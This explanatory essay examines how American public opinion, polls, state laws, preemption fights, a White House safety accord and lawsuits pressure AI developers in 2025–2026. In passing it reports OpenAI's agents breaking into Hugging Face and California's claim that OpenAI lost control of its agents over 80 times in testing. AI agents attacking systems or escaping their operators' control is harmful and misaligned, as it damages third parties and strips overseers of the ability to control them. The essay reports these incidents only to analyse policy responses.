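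Politicians sometimes combined the two kinds of message. After winning re-election in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff said that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. His remark made a remote danger part of a familiar complaint about the rich, which is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

Fear of catastrophe has also led a small group to fund a large political campaign, even if warnings about it don't persuade most of the public. Much of Public First's $63 million came from AI safety campaigners, and according to NDTV Profit, the defeat of Bores mobilised more of them.

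## How public opinion puts pressure on AI developers

Voters can sometimes vote down a data centre, as many did in November 2026, but they have no vote on how OpenAI trains a model or when Anthropic releases one. Public opinion affects those decisions only if someone else, such as a legislator, a state attorney general, a customer or an employee, acts on it. These people usually have other reasons to act as well, so a company that becomes more careful is not necessarily doing so because of public opinion.

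### Permits, customers and staff

Public opinion most clearly puts pressure on AI companies where they need local permission to build. In March 2026, AI companies signed voluntary pledges to build their own power plants. According to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the White House had pressed them to act as electricity prices and opposition to data centres rose. The pledges addressed opponents' most common complaint, which was electricity costs.

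Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale warns investors that growing, better organised resistance to data centres threatens its supply of computing power. Such resistance can make AI slower and more expensive to build, but it gives a company little reason to test its models more carefully.

Customers could pressure companies directly by taking their business elsewhere. The same filing warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could cause "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Companies must list possible risks in these filings, so the warning doesn't show that any customers have left.

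Buyers don't seem to have punished OpenAI much after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% from the second quarter to the third, but says it struggled compared with OpenAI and other rivals, partly because people disliked some of its models. Businesses want software that behaves predictably, which overlaps with safety. But a bank that switches to a more reliable model is protecting itself, so its choice is weak evidence about public fear of AI.

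Employees probably have more influence than customers, because companies compete hard for skilled researchers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and it flatters his company. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they care little about.

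In July 2026, employees of several leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* counted 1,293 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They also wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

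Those reasons come from the signatories' work, not from polls. Employees may influence public opinion more than it influences them. In September, the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X that called for a pause. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits that post with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

### The fight over preemption

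Federal preemption of state AI laws is the best test of whether public opinion influences legislation, because senators have voted on it and both sides have commissioned polls. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. States that defied the moratorium would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding.

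In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues compared the vote with a poll they had run that April. They found that 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, as did 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. They concluded that lawmakers were aligned with the public "whatever motivated" them, which is a sensible reservation. The poll's question on regulation did not specify which level of government should write the rules. State officials from both parties, including 17 Republican governors, had also opposed the moratorium, and they had their own powers to protect. Amodei had opposed it too, calling it "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

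Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, and each side had polls to cite. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked voters to choose between one national policy on AI development and separate state policies. It published the results in its *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) and again in November (TechNet, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies had YouGov ask whether Congress should put preemption in the defence bill. Two later polls asked about the dispute without tying it to that bill. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports which level of government people wanted to take the lead, and the AI Policy Institute asked how much authority states should keep.

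| Poll | Subject of the question | For federal control | For state authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or separate state policies | 76% | 24% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or separate state policies | 71% | 29% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Preemption in the defence bill | 19% | 57% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Which level of government should lead | 52% | 15% |
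| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether states may regulate AI | 16% | 70% |

The AI Policy Institute's answers show how the same public could produce both sides' majorities. Half of its respondents wanted states to act until Congress passed federal rules, 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. People in the largest group could choose a single national policy in TechNet's poll and still oppose preemption in the other. Leaving out the 14% who gave none of these answers,

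accept federal rules in the end: (50 + 16)/86 ≈ 77%

want states free to act for now: (50 + 20)/86 ≈ 81%.

The first figure is close to TechNet's results. The second is close to the Institute for Family Studies' result if its undecided respondents are also left out (57/76 = 75%). The disagreement between the polls was therefore mostly about timing. Neither campaign said in its headline that many of its supporters might also support the other side.

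Wording probably helped each side too. In November, TechNet reminded voters that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills, then asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat "adversaries like China". Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 70% thought Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and other technology, but the poll's statement included the reason that stopping them could weaken protections for children. Many people had no firm view. When Annenberg offered that option, 33% said they weren't sure who should lead. In the YouGov poll, 43% of Trump voters opposed preemption, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure, according to the Institute for Family Studies.

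Campaigners used these numbers to press particular politicians. Demand Progress published its November 2025 poll just after the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had avoided taking a position on preemption, and pointed out that most Democratic voters wanted their leaders to oppose it. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) reports that the attempt to put preemption in the defence bill failed. The polls may have helped, but their separate effect is unknown because Demand Progress had also organised over 250 groups and 61,000 petition actions.

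Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft compromise that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Tech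 Oversight Project (2026), which opposed the draft, had polled likely voters in both sponsors' districts in May. A local poll puts more pressure on a member of Congress than a national one, because only local voters can vote the member out.

A narrower bill by the same two sponsors, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new requirements for developers to disclose risks, undergo third-party audits or report incidents. On November 19, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that she may proceed without Obernolte now that Democrats have won majorities in both chambers.

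As of early December, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, who objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, head of an industry association, argued that inconsistent state rules would be especially expensive for small businesses.

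### State laws and California's suit

State laws have changed what developers do, though not always by much. Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most advanced ones), but it also keeps its own separate safety policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another that they actually follow.

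The link between these laws and public opinion is plausible but uneven. In Republican-led Texas, a bipartisan law that took effect in 2026 forbids companies to develop AI that encourages people to harm themselves, and requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public. Colorado, by contrast, loosened its rules even though national majorities favor regulation. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

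Lawsuits depend even less on majority opinion. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, misled the public about its safety, and created a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers or harms the community. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them.

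California elects its attorney general, so public anger may affect which cases he brings. But the suit rests on what OpenAI did, and the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on how Californians feel about AI. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found. The company had already begun strengthening its safeguards after the July attack, so the suit can't have caused those changes, though it could lead to others.

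### The White House agreement

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It recommends that companies adopt internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and unintended actions by AI models, have a team monitor those controls, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

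The companies later agreed to deadlines of December 31, 2026, for hiring auditors and setting up monitoring teams, and January 31, 2027, for having minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Public opinion probably influenced the administration here. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax earlier in September, then signed a safety accord five weeks before the midterms. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to address public concern without new government rules, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. But the incidents over the summer and lobbying by the companies could also have changed his mind.

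The accord also gives the public less than it asked for. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll wanted safety reviews to be required, not voluntary. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal office that tests AI models, noted that the companies planned to set their own terms for audits and choose their evaluators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026).

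### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei now says voluntary promises are not enough. On November 30, he outlined a federal law that would require developers to assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, submit to independent tests, and give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The government could block models it considered unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend).

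David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping rules to suit themselves. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the approach would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In September he had told Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to slow down if they were worried, since their companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. He wrote that demanding their preferred rules first would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

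The costs depend on how lawmakers write the rules. For example, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft applied its strictest duties only to large developers. But exempting everyone else would leave a gap, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

Evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. Amodei opposed the 2025 moratorium and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company that wanted weak, uniform rules would want federal law to override state laws. But a company's lobbying is usually better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's writing, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

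Sacks is right that developers can slow down somewhat on their own, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows, but competition limits how far they will go. By thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic won't slow down substantially unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

### Separating opinion from other pressures

Worry about AI barely changed in Quinnipiac's polls between March and September 2026, so it can't by itself explain why several companies called for limits in the autumn. The incidents and the warnings from staff were new. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay, neither about public opinion: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

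American developers face the same public but have responded differently. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump in September that he agreed there was too much alarm about AI. These differences must come from something other than public opinion, such as a company's staff, its business or the beliefs of its leaders.

Public opinion seems to matter more to how officials respond once something has gone wrong. If few voters had cared about AI, Trump could have ignored the break-in at Hugging Face more easily. The share of Americans who ranked AI among the government's top priorities nearly doubled between August and October, so politicians had more to lose by doing nothing just as the companies were asking for action.

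Companies can also benefit from responding to public concern. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and one analyst told the Associated Press that a reputation for safety could attract investors and keep smaller rivals out. "People want to know AI is being developed safely," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Polls support the first claim but give less support to the second, since most Americans want companies to meet independent standards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who campaigns for AI safety, fears that such statements from companies use up political will that could have produced something better.

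### Claims of division and claims of consensus

Lawmakers who think the public is split may do less than the public wants. In March 2026, Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reported that an AI law would be hard to pass because it needed Democratic votes in the Senate "as public divisions over AI run deep". Although the parties in Congress were divided over the bill, most of their voters supported regulating AI. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats had favoured it in a Vanderbilt University poll a month earlier.

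A Republican senator who believes her voters are evenly split on regulation will expect a vote for it to lose her about as much support as it gains. She can avoid the risk by doing nothing. If she knew that 61% of Republicans favoured regulation, the vote would look much safer.

Nobody seems to have measured whether lawmakers misjudge opinion on AI in this way, and their inaction has other explanations. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that lawmakers in both parties wanted more guardrails in September, but that Trump opposed them, the House Speaker largely deferred to him, and even narrow bills had failed. Senator Rick Scott of Florida doubted that a Congress unable to pass a budget could regulate AI.

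Claims of consensus can mislead too, because advocates can use broad agreement to promote a particular bill. In a July 2026 poll that Anthropic paid for, 75% of Massachusetts voters said they would support an AI bill before the state legislature, according to the public broadcaster GBH (2026). Few of those voters can have read the bill. Support for California's SB 1047 depended heavily on how pollsters described it, so the 75% may partly reflect a favourable description. TechNet similarly used the popularity of national standards to argue against state laws before Congress had written any such standards.

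After the midterms, Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. They cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of respondents said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In other accounts of the poll, that figure was for data centres alone, which local residents had many reasons to oppose. A candidate who won by campaigning on electricity bills has no clear mandate for or against Amodei's 60-day wait.

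### Whether policy should follow opinion

Schneier on Security argues that federal policy has followed industry lobbyists despite large majorities for regulation, and much of the evidence supports this. VandeHei and Allen point out that there were still no new federal laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, and the government's emphasis on innovation did not match what Americans chose in the seven-country experiment. Public opinion has had more success in stopping things, including the 2025 moratorium and many data centres, which people can agree to do without agreeing on an alternative.

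Passing a law requires that second kind of agreement, and one reply to Schneier is that the public hasn't reached it. In an August 2023 poll collected by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI. Balara (2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 54% of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states, and voters could choose all three. Lawmakers can learn little from these answers about who should audit a model or what should happen if it fails, but that is hardly an argument for having no rules, since voters seldom design the regulations they want.

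Others would give more weight to experts, because badly designed rules could do harm. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so a law that approved models one by one could give risky work a "stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to Amodei's plan, and it can't be settled by polling. But deferring to experts wouldn't justify leaving things as they are, since most of the AI experts Pew surveyed also worried that the government would do too little. Experts are better placed than voters to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and to judge which tests might prevent one, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance people should have to accept.

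Competition with China also limits public pressure on AI developers, because most voters have not agreed to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Whether they would may depend on how big a lead they think the United States has. TechNet found in June 2025 that 47% of voters thought the United States was ahead in AI and 26% thought China was. A year later, the adults in Pew's survey were more likely to put China ahead. The questions and samples differed, so opinion may not have changed that much. Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to leave time for precautions. Voters who agree with him can support a delay without expecting to lose the race, but those who think China is already ahead may see it as giving up.
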